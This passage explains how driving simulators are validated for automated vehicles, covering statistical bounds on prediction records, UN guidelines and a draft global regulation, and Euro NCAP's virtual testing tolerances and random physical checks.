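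A developer with a long history of updates can use it as evidence of how well the simulator will predict the effect of the next one. Suppose a simulator has correctly predicted ten times in a row whether an update would make the car safer. If updates are independent and the next one resembles the previous ones, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next prediction is wrong is about 26%. This record is more relevant than a high r across scenes for the current model. However, it builds up slowly and might no longer apply after a switch to a new network design.

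### What assessors require

The United Nations' first guidelines on this subject were the 2022 guidelines for the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM). GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as superseded and reports that the UN's forum on vehicle regulations endorsed new guidelines in November 2024. Regulators have since drawn on the new guidelines to write binding rules.

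The resulting proposal for a global technical regulation requires manufacturers to validate a system with virtual, track and real-world testing, so simulation alone isn't enough. They must also present a documented safety case and monitor vehicles after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft focuses on how manufacturers assure safety and doesn't rely on explicit performance metrics, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This documentation would be most useful if it named the version of the driving software used to validate the simulator.

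Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets numerical limits. Its rules cover emergency braking and similar assistance systems, not self-driving cars, but the method could be adapted. Under *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, a manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests. It then uses the simulation to predict a colour, from green to red, for each combination of conditions in a grid. Euro NCAP picks some of these combinations at random, tests the car under those conditions and compares the results with the simulated data.

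The simulated and physical acceleration curves must have a similarity score of at least 0.5 under an ISO standard. For the standard tests, some key values must also be close. For example, when the car approaches something ahead of it, the simulated and physical times to collision at the start of automatic braking must agree to within 0.2 seconds, and the impact speeds to within one metre per second. Euro NCAP has marked these limits as provisional. It rejects the simulation evidence for a group of scenarios if fewer than 75% of the physical checks in that group meet the criteria.

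Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), updated in July, requires three to five random physical tests per scenario in the standard range and two in the extended range, where small variations are added. If a test doesn't give the predicted colour, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and both have to pass. The random selection leaves out cells predicted to be red, the worst colour, so the tests can reveal missed failures but not false alarms. This is sensible when the manufacturer has a strong incentive to predict good results. But if a fifth of the predictions for a scenario were wrong, three random tests would still all match the predictions about half the time.

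These checks use the car being rated, so Euro NCAP doesn't have to assume that agreement carries over from an earlier model. But they provide limited evidence about software that relies on cameras. The protocol allows the simulation to assume perfect perception, meaning that the virtual car detects every object within its sensors' range, and the simulation's control algorithm only has to be "similar" to the one in the car.
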